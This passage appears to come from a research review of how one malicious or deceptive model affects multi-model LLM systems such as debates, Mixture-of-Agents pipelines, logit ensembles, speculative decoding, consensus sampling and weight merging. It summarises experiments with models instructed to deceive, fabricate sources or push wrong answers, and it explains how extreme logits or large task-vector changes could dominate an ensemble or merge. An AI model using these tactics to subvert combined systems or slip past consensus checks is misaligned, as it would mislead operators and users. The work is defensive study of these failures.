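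The absolute rates are higher than ordinary debates would produce, because the team chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The team also presented the correct answer to the model as its own earlier answer, though the model had actually given it in only about half of the cases. The comparison between a bare answer and an argument is more reliable, although the arguments were longer as well as more specific.

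Batra and colleagues separated the effects of the answer and the reasoning in another way. They removed one or the other from peers' messages and measured how far the rest moved the model reading them towards the peer's choice. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone shifted the log-odds between the two choices by 0.59 and the reasoning alone by 1.31, so reasoning accounted for 69% of their sum of 1.90. The reasoning often makes the answer obvious, so some of its effect may still be conformity.

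Nilayam and colleagues varied the malicious model's message from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation and found no trend in the flip rate (7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0%), which seems to contradict the findings above. They conclude that having a peer committed to a wrong answer matters more than how well that peer argues. But they tested this on gpt-4.1 with MATH-hard, where the malicious model had raised the flip rate only from 8.7% to 9.1%, so a better argument had little to improve on. Testing it on the Llama-3.1-70B panel would have been more informative.

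The best evidence for conformity comes from examining models' internal activations. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The rate at which models gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou then checked whether the model's activations still pointed to the original intermediate step, in this case Spain.

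Three of the four models still represented the original step. In Qwen3.5-4B, it was among the 100 most strongly represented words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated step was. The difference was 22 to 24 points in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. So a model can state the group's answer while still representing a fact that contradicts it, as one would expect if it complied without being persuaded. The result doesn't prove this, because the model may work out "Spain" again from the question alone, and it may represent a fact without believing the answer that follows from it.

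The same experiment shows that the number of opponents can't be the whole explanation. When there were still three peers giving the wrong capital, but they named the country correctly, the share of Llama models that gave in dropped from 90% to 8%. Mentioning Spain may also help the model recall the right answer, so this isn't a pure test of argument quality. A single peer giving a bare wrong answer swayed the models at most 10% of the time.

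The experiments suggest that a lone malicious model's success depends mainly on its argument and on how unsure the other models are, and that once it has persuaded one of them, conformity helps its answer spread. Batra and colleagues examined three-model debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimously, and found that the models settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. All the models in those debates were honest, but a malicious model that persuades one of two honest peers creates the same kind of majority.

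Reputation adds to the effect. Batra and colleagues showed models the same message with different descriptions of its source. Describing the source as having a strong track record rather than a poor one shifted the reading model by 0.56 to 1.91 in log-odds, while describing it as a professor rather than a member of the public shifted it by 0.01 to 0.79. A system that shows its models one another's past scores would therefore give extra influence to a malicious model that had earned good ones. A confident model can have a similar effect without being malicious. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of three models, but another model cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes of verdict.

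Agreement at the end of a debate is consequently poor evidence that the answer is right. If ρ is the correlation between the models' successes and failures, three models are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. After twelve rounds, Batra and colleagues put this number at 1.02 to 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for models that reconsidered the same questions without communicating. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after three rounds of debate than after separate reconsideration.

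Honest debate between copies of one model brings little benefit. It improved accuracy by about one point over a simple vote on the first answers in two of the three models that Batra and colleagues tested. Hao and colleagues found no gain over letting each copy reconsider alone, although the debate used 57% more tokens. An operator with a panel of identical models could take the vote before the models read one another's answers and lose very little accuracy, and a malicious participant could then vote but not argue. The large gains come from debating with a stronger outside model, as in the Llama-3.1-70B panel, but corrupting that model would also do the most harm.

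## Layered pipelines: why the malicious model's position matters

In a debate, every model reads the others' answers and can reply to them. A layered system passes text in one direction, and a single model writes the final answer the user sees. The harm from a malicious model in a layered system depends on which models read its output and whether another model is doing the same job.

### A false claim in a 3-3-1 system

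Mixture-of-Agents is a widely used layered design. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a version with seven models, written 3-3-1. The three models in the first layer each answer the user's question alone. Software pastes their answers together with the question and sends the result to all three models in the second layer, which write improved answers. The aggregator then reads the second layer's answers and writes the final reply. If x is the user's question and yᵢ is the set of answers from layer i, every model in layer i + 1 receives

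x ⊕ yᵢ

where ⊕ means joining the texts, usually with some added instructions.

Suppose a malicious model in the first layer gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, and the other two give the right one. Each of the three second-layer models receives all three answers and can drop the wrong one. If two of them keep it, the aggregator receives the same wrong year from two honest models. The aggregator doesn't receive the first layer's text, so it can't trace both copies to one source. A malicious model in the second layer sends its answer directly to the aggregator, but the aggregator also receives two honest answers.

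A false claim can fade as models rewrite it. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), coordinated comments shifted one model's judgement, and that model passed its conclusion down a chain. When the later models couldn't read the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs, or about a third per handoff if each reduced it by the same proportion. More of the shift survived when every model could read the comments.

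### One deceptive model among seven

Wolf and colleagues first tested their system on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests. A judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4, and the win rate is the share of the system's replies that the judge prefers, adjusted for length. The aggregator, Llama-3.1-70B, had a win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% with six honest models supplying answers. The researchers then told one second-layer model, the larger Llama-3.1-405B, to argue that the first layer's answers were wrong, and allowed it to invent research results and news articles. The win rate fell to 37.9%, which erased the gain from using seven models.

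Losing the honest 405B model probably explains little of the drop, because the system still won 46.5% with an honest Llama-3.1-8B in the same position.

The researchers stress that the largest model did the most harm when made deceptive. Making the 405B model deceptive lowered the win rate by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 for Mixtral-8x22B. The smallest model did more harm than the middle one, but each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain their order.

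A larger aggregator gave little protection on this test. When Mixtral was the deceiver, the system lost 6.2 points with an 8B aggregator and 4.5 points with either a 70B or a 405B one.

### Advisers who already know the answer

The second test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator saw the question and the four options but not the passage, so it had to rely on the other six models. Llama-3.1-70B got 46.2% right without help.

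The researchers told the honest models the right answer and asked them to hint at it without stating it. The test therefore measures whether the aggregator can tell good advice from bad, but provides little evidence about whether the system could work out the answer. In a real system, honest models would sometimes be wrong, which would make a deceiver harder to spot.

Deceivers were either promoters or opposers. A promoter received the same instructions as an honest model, but with a wrong answer marked as correct, so it wasn't told that it was arguing for a falsehood. An opposer also argued against the right answer and didn't have to stick to the passage.

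With Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator, one opposer in the second layer lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%, while a promoter in the same position lowered it only to 96.4%. The size of the aggregator made a clear difference here, unlike on AlpacaEval. One opposer lowered accuracy by 26 points with the 8B aggregator and by 7 points with the 405B aggregator.

Wolf and colleagues' best-known result on this test is much worse, a fall from 92.8% to 44.3%. They gave each model a different part of the passage, but they also used Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator and stopped showing the opposer the first layer's answers. Their full results make it possible to separate the effects of these three changes.

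| Aggregator | Passage | Opposer sees first layer's answers | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, one opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Whole | Yes | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Split | Yes | 97.2% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Split | No | 97.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Split | Yes | 97.2% | 68.7% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Split | No | 97.2% | 44.3% |

(For the honest Mixtral system, the paper gives 92.8% in the text and 97.2% in its full results. This is why it describes the same drop as both 48.5% and 53%.)

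Splitting the passage lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Hiding the first layer's answers from the opposer lowered it by a further 12, as did switching to Mixtral, and those two changes together lowered it by 36. Most of the drop therefore comes from using an aggregator that is easier to mislead and an opposer that doesn't see the honest arguments. Splitting the passage probably makes a system more vulnerable, since it lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator, but the effect was fairly modest.

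### Removing the deceiver

When each model has only part of the passage, excluding one loses information. Wolf and colleagues found that the deceiver's false argument did far more harm than leaving its text out. When they withheld that text from the aggregator, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 89.4% in the worst case, and from 68.5% to 94.0% with Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator.

Losing information would matter more in practice than it did here, because the remaining models already knew the answer and could hint at it without the missing part of the passage. If a real system excluded the only model that had read the decisive paragraph, the others might have no basis for an answer.

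The removal test also shows how much these scores can vary. Removing a promoter or an opposer should leave the same honest system, but with Mixtral that system scored 96.4% in one case and 89.4% in the other. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so something else probably changed between the runs. Differences of a few points between single results in this study are therefore weak evidence.

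### First layer or second?

Wolf and colleagues tested whether the models closest to the aggregator have the most influence over it. They placed three opposers in different positions, and every model except the aggregator read the whole passage.

| Opposers in first layer | Opposers in second layer | Accuracy if second-layer opposers see first layer's answers | Accuracy if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
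| 3 | 0 | 23% | n/a |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 1 | 2 | 45% | 35% |
| 0 | 3 | 64% | 9% |

Three opposers did much more harm in the first layer than in the second. According to the researchers, honest answers from the first layer make it harder for the second layer to write a convincing lie. False answers from the first layer also influence the second. The honest models in the second layer had the passage and the right answer, but after reading three false arguments, they wrote hints from which the aggregator answered correctly only 23% of the time.

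The last column supports this explanation. When the second-layer opposers couldn't see the honest answers, accuracy fell from 64% to 9%, and the second layer became the more damaging place for a malicious model. Telling deceivers to ignore or doubt what they read had almost no effect. In a smaller test with promoters, these instructions lowered accuracy from 87% to about 84%, whereas hiding the text lowered it to 32%. An attacker who runs the malicious model can delete the first layer's answers before the model reads them, so an operator shouldn't count on accuracy staying at 64%.

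The most damaging position also depends on what the attacker wants. Three opposers in the second layer that hadn't seen the honest answers almost always stopped the aggregator from choosing the right option, but it chose their preferred wrong option only 38% of the time. Opposers in the first layer got their preferred answer 70% of the time. Promoters got theirs more often from the second layer (61%) than from the first (30%).

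None of this shows where a single malicious model would do the most harm, because the published results only include lone deceivers in the second layer. A lone deceiver in the first layer would have two honest neighbours, and their answers might leave the second layer much better protected than it was in the test where all three first-layer models lied.

### Chains, flat groups and hierarchies

Many layered systems divide the work by role, with one agent planning, another writing code and a third testing it. An agent here is a language model with a particular role and instructions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six such systems, running each on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4o. They sorted them into three structures:

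- linear, in which each agent passes its work to the next
- flat, in which agents talk back and forth as equals
- hierarchical, which combines both, usually with one agent above the others

The researchers corrupted one agent at a time. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle errors, or left the agent unchanged and intercepted its messages, replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

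On a scale from 0 to 100, average scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. By task, they fell by 22.6 points for programming, 9.9 for maths, 5.4 for judging which of two texts is better and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can break a program, but a translation with one poor sentence is still mostly right.

Even the linear systems did better than a corrupted model alone. GPT-3.5 alone fell from 48 to 22 with rewritten instructions and to 32 with altered output. The linear systems that used it scored 38 in both cases.

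### Is the hierarchy what protects?

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical designs, but their averages don't compare the structures on equal terms. One linear system and one flat system could only write programs. The published totals add up only if every pairing of system and task counts equally, which makes programming two-fifths of the average for linear and flat systems but only a quarter for hierarchical ones. Programming cost 22.6 points on average and the other tasks about 6.7, so this imbalance alone would create a gap of

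(0.40 − 0.25) × (22.6 − 6.7) ≈ 2.4 points

in favour of the hierarchical systems. That is almost half of their lead over flat systems, though only a small part of their lead over linear ones.

Looking at programming alone removes the imbalance. These are the scores with GPT-3.5 and altered messages.

| System | Structure | Corrupted agent | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Coder | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
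| Self-collaboration | Linear | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | Debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |

The linear systems did no worse than the flat ones here, and MetaGPT lost the same number of points as the hierarchical AgentVerse. Only MAD stands out. Its two debaters each argue for an answer and a judge decides, so the corrupted agent has a direct competitor. In both linear systems, the corrupted agent was the only coder. A tester could reject its program but had no other program to use instead.

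Redundancy therefore seems a better explanation than hierarchy, at least in this table. Huang and colleagues come close to saying this when they attribute the resilience of hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same sub-task. AgentVerse also fits the redundancy explanation if, as the paper's role names suggest, it had one solver working with a planner and a critic.

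Redundancy can't fully explain these results. With GPT-4o and rewritten instructions, the linear systems lost 37 points on average and the flat ones lost 11, even though a single agent wrote the programs in both linear systems and apparently in the flat ones too. Feedback may explain the difference. In a flat system, a partner that notices an error can send the work back, which a strict chain doesn't allow.

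Feedback can even turn an injected error into an improvement. In one Camel run, the researchers added a bug next to an existing one, and the partner's request for a correction led to fixes for both. But feedback helps only if the partner notices the problem. A false comment that the bug had been corrected was enough to get faulty code past all six systems.

An outside check can matter more than the system's structure or the number of agents. Self-collaboration runs its programs through a compiler, which catches syntax errors. It lost less than one point to syntax errors but 35 points to semantic errors. AgentVerse lost 29 points to syntax errors, more than the linear MetaGPT did.

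Huang and colleagues also found that corrupting the agent that assigns the work does more harm than corrupting the one that carries it out, but the evidence is thin. In the programming systems, the difference was only about seven or eight problems out of 164. In AgentVerse, corrupting the planner as well as the solver reduced the maths score from 16% to 2%, while corrupting the critic instead of the planner reduced it only to 14%. But this test had just 50 questions, and when the attack altered messages instead of rewriting instructions, the scores for the planner and the critic differed by one question.

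### Newer evidence

Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the Mixture-of-Agents experiment with 2026 models, but several newer studies test whether the protection comes from structure or redundancy.

The clearest comparison comes from *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between honest agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. Systems with a flat layout completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for a chain and 3.2% for a hierarchy. The flat layout was the chain plus one extra connection that carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. The hierarchy had one supervisor and one worker, with no such backup. Almost all of the flat layout's advantage came from faults in the last handoff, where the extra connection could replace the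 damaged message.

That connection wouldn't help against a malicious worker, because both routes would carry the same false evidence. Protecting against a malicious model requires another model to do the same work independently. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) uses this idea in a defence that compares several agents' answers to the same sub-task. The defence works as long as malicious agents are in the minority and the honest agents' answers are good enough to resemble one another.

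Having several agents solve the same problem doesn't always protect a system from a compromised agent. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked one agent at a time in six systems. The table shows results for the two that combine several answers to the same question. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the attacks were meant to make the system fail its task.

| System | Medical questions | Maths | Programming |
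|---|---|---|---|
| Self Consistency | 61.3% → 57.0% | 73.5% → 19.5% | 52.8% → 13.8% |
| LLM Debate | 70.0% → 57.1% | 69.2% → 27.2% | 54.4% → 7.9% |

Two things probably explain the difference. The medical questions are multiple choice, so honest agents can easily agree on an option and outvote an attacker, while two correct programs may look different. The attacks also included instructions aimed at the other agents, which can compromise the agents meant to provide backup.

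An and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of connections determines how robust a system is. When they changed the agents' roles but kept the connections fixed, an attack that had succeeded almost every time became largely ineffective. Apparent robustness can also be a side effect of poor performance. Camel often resisted the attacks best, but it solved only 14.4% of the programming problems even without an attack.

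Other results give no consistent ranking of structures. *ResMAS* (2026) found that hierarchical systems were more resilient than centralised ones given identical instructions, and that more agents and more connections generally improved resilience. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI, cites a study in which decentralised systems contained local errors best and systems with a shared pool of information did worst.

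The evidence for feedback is more consistent, though still limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial faults in three designs. The designs that could send work back neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. A final review stage protects less well. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), later reviewers rarely restored a correct result once an attack had succeeded.

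Stronger models haven't reliably solved the problem. An and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini to attacks meant to make the system fail. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), one of three agents running on gpt-oss-120b gave deliberately wrong answers to difficult exam questions. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points in a debate system and 10 points in two others, but by only 2.9 points in the paper's own system, which learns which agents should communicate. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have had only 70 questions, so the drops would be six, seven and two questions.

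## Combining next-token scores: how far one model can move the result

Debates and layered systems combine finished pieces of text. At the logit level, the software instead combines the models' scores for each next token, so a malicious model never presents an argument or answer of its own. Its influence depends on how the software combines the scores, and the two most obvious ways of averaging give very different results when one model is malicious.

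### Three formulas

Suppose n models have read the same prompt and partial answer. Model i gives each possible next token y a logit Lᵢ(y). The system combines the models' scores to select one token, and every model continues from it. If a malicious model causes a bad token to be selected, the honest models also have to continue from that token.

Logit averaging gives each token the score

L(y) = (1/n) Σ Lᵢ(y)

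and converts the result into probabilities afterwards. Probability averaging converts each model's logits first and then computes

p(y) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y)

where the weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to one. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes this second version as the conventional one. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), explains its appeal: averaging evens out the random errors of individual models. A malicious model's errors need not be random.

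Contrastive decoding uses only two models from the pool, the ones that scored best and worst on practice questions:

L = L_best + λ(L_best − L_worst)

Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so the combined score is 1.2 L_best − 0.2 L_worst. The subtraction is meant to amplify what the best model has learned and the worst has not.

### One malicious model out of three

Take a case with only two possible tokens, one right and one wrong. Two honest models each give the right token a logit 2 higher than the wrong one. A malicious model favours the wrong token by d. With logit averaging, the right token's lead is

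(2 + 2 − d) / 3

so the wrong token wins once d exceeds 4. At d = 10 it has a probability of 88%, and at d = 100 it is practically certain.

With probability averaging, a lead of 2 logits becomes a probability of about 0.88. Even if the malicious model gives the right token no chance at all, the average is

(0.88 + 0.88 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.59

and the right token still wins. The malicious model can't do any worse than this, because a probability can't fall below zero.

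Probability averaging limits one model's influence, unlike logit averaging. Under probability averaging, a model with weight w can move a token's probability by at most w from what the honest models would have given it. If the software always picks the most probable token, a malicious model can change the choice only when the honest models' top token leads by less than w/(1 − w). With equal weights, that is 50 percentage points in a pool of three models and 20 in a pool of six. The honest models' lead is often smaller than that, and *When to Ensemble* (2025) notes that a model that is weak rather than malicious can also make a wrong token the most probable.

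Averaging logits is a problem because they have no fixed scale. Doubling all of a model's logits leaves its top-ranked token unchanged but doubles the model's contribution to the average. An overconfident honest model can gain extra influence this way by accident.

Averaging probabilities limits a model's influence on each token, but not on the whole answer. Sampling from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking one model at random for each token and sampling the token from that model. In a pool of three equally weighted models, the chance that the malicious one supplies none of the first ten tokens is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Most of the tokens it supplies might be harmless, but one word at the start can turn a refusal into compliance.

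### Why averaging showed no damage in *Among Us*

Yang and colleagues tested averaging and contrastive decoding with the fine-tuned and inverted-reward models.

| Test | Averaging, honest | + Fine-tuned | + Reward inverted | Contrastive, honest | + Fine-tuned | + Reward inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoNot | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.454 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.556 |
| SafetyBench | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.788 | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.699 |
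| GSM8k | 0.596 | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.565 | 0.371 | 0.220 |
| NLGraph | 0.464 | 0.448 | 0.465 | 0.456 | 0.433 | 0.438 |
| MMLU-redux | 0.282 | 0.272 | 0.291 | 0.238 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.582 | 0.611 | 0.603 | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.360 |
| HumanEval | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.793 |
| DS-1000 | 0.186 | 0.168 | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| IFBench | 0.232 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
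| IFEval | 0.464 | 0.446 | 0.486 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.524 |

With averaging, the total score rose by nearly 3% whichever malicious model was added. Fourteen of the 20 scores went up, and the researchers marked none of the six drops as statistically significant. The inverted-reward model failed every HumanEval problem on its own, but the pool solved slightly more of them when it was included.

The researchers attribute this result to each model's small coefficient in the average. That would be a good explanation if the system averaged probabilities, but when it averages logits, a small coefficient only means that an attacker needs a larger logit difference to change the result. If five honest models each score the right token 2 higher than the wrong one, a sixth can still outweigh them by scoring the wrong token more than 10 higher.

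A more likely explanation is that nobody had trained these malicious models to exploit the averaging. They had learned to write bad answers on their own, and nothing in their training rewarded extreme scores at the tokens that matter most. They also had to continue text that the honest models had mostly chosen. In the earlier cookie problem, the fine-tuned model's solution matches the correct one until the subtraction, so in a pool it might have differed from the others at only a few tokens. An attacker who knew that the system averaged logits could move the result much further.

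It is unclear whether the system averaged logits. Yang and colleagues say it did, but they used the *MoCo* library, and Feng and colleagues' paper on that library describes the method as averaging probabilities. According to the library's public documentation, it merges logits. If the software averaged probabilities, the experiment shows a method with a built-in limit on each model's influence working as expected, and is no evidence about logit averaging.

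The weights in the paper's appendix are also odd because they don't add up to 1. Every model gets 1/3, for a total of 5/3 with the five honest models and 2 with the pool of six. If the software applied these weights to logits literally, each of the six models would still have one-sixth of the influence, but the combined scores would be twice the average. That has the same effect as halving the temperature from 0.7 to 0.35. With five models the effective temperature would be 0.42, so adding any sixth model would make the output slightly less random, which might account for some of the small gains.

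The 1/3 could also be carried over from Feng and colleagues' experiments, which used pools of three. If only three of the six models took part, the malicious one might not have been among them. But adding the fine-tuned model raised the GSM8k score by almost 9 points, about four times the standard error, so that model probably took part.

### How subtracting a malicious model can do harm

Contrastive decoding was less robust. Its total score fell by 4% with the fine-tuned model and 7% with the inverted-reward model. The 7% drop would be 15% without SafetyBench, where the honest system had started far below a single unaltered Qwen model. The worst result was on GSM8k, where the inverted-reward model lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.220.

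The paper doesn't report which models ranked best and worst, but judging by the GSM8k scores, the malicious model almost certainly ranked worst and an honest model ranked best. If the malicious model had ranked in the middle, the system would not have used it and the score would have stayed near 0.565. To rank best, it would have had to beat every honest model on 200 practice problems. That is very unlikely to have happened by luck, because on its own, it scored 0.348 on the test, while the best honest model probably scored near 0.565, since it supplied most of the combined score. The system therefore lost three-fifths of its accuracy by subtracting the malicious model's scores.

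This is less strange than it sounds. In the two-token example, suppose the best model favours the right token by 2 and the worst model favours it by g. The combined lead is

1.2 × 2 − 0.2 × g

so the wrong token wins if g exceeds 12. A model that ranks last can therefore do damage by being extremely confident in the right token.

With a full vocabulary, a nonsense token can also win. If its logit is 8 below the right token's in the best model and 60 below it in the worst, the right token's combined lead is 1.2 × 8 − 0.2 × 60 = −2.4, so the nonsense token wins. Something like this may have happened in one of the paper's IFEval examples, an advertisement that breaks into stray brackets and a meaningless string of characters. The user had asked for the word "unfortunately" three to five times, but the system kept writing "unluckily", which could happen if the subtracted model had strongly predicted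 the requested word.

These failures suggest that the contrastive method used logits, although Feng and colleagues write its formula with probabilities as well. Subtracting a fifth of a probability could change the top token only when the best model gave its leading candidates similar probabilities, and it could hardly produce nonsense.

On other tests, the subtraction did no harm or even helped. The inverted-reward model almost never refused a CocoNot request when tested alone, and subtracting it made the system appear to refuse slightly more often. The IFBench score was 0.256 in all three conditions, probably because neither malicious model ranked best or worst and the system used the same two honest models each time.

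### Scores with no room to fall

Some scores were so low without a malicious model that adding one could hardly lower them. Contrastive decoding scored zero on DS-1000. On MMLU-redux, where guessing gives 0.25, averaging scored 0.282 and contrastive decoding 0.238. A single unaltered Qwen model scored 0.803 and 0.613 on these two tests. The format of the answers may have caused the DS-1000 result. Weak programming can't explain it, because both methods did well on HumanEval.

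Leaving out both tests changes the average effects by less than one percentage point, so floor effects don't explain why averaging looked robust. But they do show that an operator should consider more than robustness. In Feng and colleagues' comparison without malicious models, averaging scored 0.450 overall and contrastive decoding 0.374, while the best single model scored 0.549. An operator could lose more performance by adopting these methods than by admitting one of the malicious models in *Among Us*.

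*Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025) traces many such failures to inconsistencies between models. It suggests that a system might do better to skip combining scores when its main model is already confident, which would also give a malicious model fewer chances to interfere.

### A draft model that cannot change the answer

Speculative decoding combines two models for speed. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large target model checks them all at once. If the draft model gave a proposed token the probability p and the target model gives it q, the system accepts the token with probability

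min(1, q/p)

After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the target model considers more likely than the draft model did.

Under this rule, the draft model has no influence over what the system writes. Suppose the target gives the right token a probability of 0.88, and a malicious draft model always proposes the wrong one. The system accepts the wrong token 12% of the time and otherwise replaces it with the right one, so each token appears as often as it would if the target were writing alone. This guarantee requires p to be the true probability of the proposal, which an operator can ensure when running the draft model but not when receiving proposals from someone else's server.

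A malicious draft model could still slow the system down. In *Speedbumps*, Jones (2026) used altered inputs to make honest draft and target models disagree, which in some cases made the system slower than it would be with no draft model. *Mistletoe* (2026) describes a similar attack that removes the speed gain while leaving the final answers largely unchanged.

To save more time, some systems accept tokens that the exact rule would reject, and so lose the guarantee. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured six such methods on a scale where 0 is the draft model's performance and 1 is the target's. Averaged over two model families, the relaxed methods scored 0.92 on maths and 0.84 on programming, but only about 0.73 on resisting attempts to bypass safeguards or insert hostile instructions. Exact checking scored between 0.94 and 0.99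 on all four measures.

The draft models in that study were honest, and the attackers controlled only the prompts, so a malicious draft model might well do more harm. The researchers traced most of the loss of security to tokens near the start of the answer. Checking those tokens more strictly cut attack success by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speed gain.

### Requiring several models to agree

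Another approach is to accept an answer only if several models could plausibly have written it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply this to whole answers. Their system picks one of k models at random, generates an answer with it, and computes how probable that answer is under every model. If the operator expects at least s of the models to be safe, the system accepts the answer with probability

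(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

For example, a system might combine two safe models with a malicious one. If the malicious model assigns its own answer a probability of 0.3 and the safe models each assign it 0.001, the system accepts that answer about 1% of the time. The system always accepts an answer to which all three models assign the same probability.

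After R rejected answers, the system returns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the others do. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s of the models to get it past this rule. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a related use of probabilities, in which a small benign model offsets the effects of poisoned data in a larger one.

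In a test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a secret number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. But the two honest sources were the same model, so their probabilities were identical. Different language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, in which case the system would nearly always abstain. The method is much better suited to short answers, such as yes or no.

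*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, safe models answered 82.9% of prompts under this version, up from 20.4% under the original method. But the share answered by unsafe models also rose, from 7.8% to 17.1%, because the original had abstained on the remaining 71.8%. When the unsafe models colluded, their share rose from 15.6% to 32.1%. The simulations did not measure whether the answers were harmful, but an operator who would rather have no answer than a malicious one should prefer the original.

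## Merging weights with a malicious model

Merging combines the models' weights once, before anyone uses the result, whereas a logit-level system combines its models at every token. A malicious model's influence therefore depends on how much of its change to the weights survives the merge. Very little seemed to survive in *Among Us*, but its malicious models were not designed for merging. Researchers who designed malicious models to be merged have transferred harmful behaviour to the merged model far more often.

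### How merging treats each contribution

If θ₀ stands for the weights of the models' shared base and θᵢ for the weights of model i after fine-tuning, the task vector Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ contains everything that fine-tuning changed. The merged model is

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ cᵢΔᵢ

The person doing the merging picks the coefficients cᵢ. In a plain average of n models, each coefficient is 1/n, so each of seven models contributes about 14% of its change. In task arithmetic, the coefficients don't have to add up to one. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the *RogueMerge* attack, describe 0.25 to 0.4 as the usual range. Adding honest models therefore shrinks a malicious model's contribution in a plain average, but not in task arithmetic with fixed coefficients.

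Greedy soup is an average with an entrance test:

1. Score every model on a set of validation questions and rank them.
2. Start with the best model.
3. Average the next model with those kept so far, and score the result.
4. Keep the new model if the score improves, and otherwise discard it.
5. Continue down the list.

Discarded models have no influence on the soup. The models that pass get equal shares, which grow as more models are discarded. If only a malicious model and one honest model pass from a pool of six, the malicious model makes up half of the result, three times its share in a plain average.

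DARE-TIES never rejects a whole model. It combines two methods that work on individual weights. DARE randomly sets a fraction p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change the same. TIES then settles disagreements. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes, discards those whose sign differs from the total's, and averages the rest. (When used alone, TIES first trims the smallest changes, as *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) explains. In the combination, random dropping replaces that step.)

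The sign vote in TIES can remove a small malicious change completely but apply a large one at full strength. Suppose three honest models change a weight by +0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, and a malicious model changes it by −0.3. The total is +0.1, so TIES discards the malicious change. If the malicious change is −0.6 instead, the total is −0.2, so TIES discards the three honest changes and moves the weight by −0.6. A plain average would have moved it by only −0.05.

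### Results from *Among Us*

Yang and colleagues tested both methods with the fine-tuned and inverted-reward models.

| Test | Greedy soup, honest | + Fine-tuned | + Reward inverted | DARE-TIES, honest | + Fine-tuned | + Reward inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoNot | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.430 | 0.549 | 0.540 | 0.529 |
| SafetyBench | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.830 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| GSM8k | 0.535 | 0.530 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.585 | 0.523 |
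| NLGraph | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.518 | 0.605 | 0.145 |
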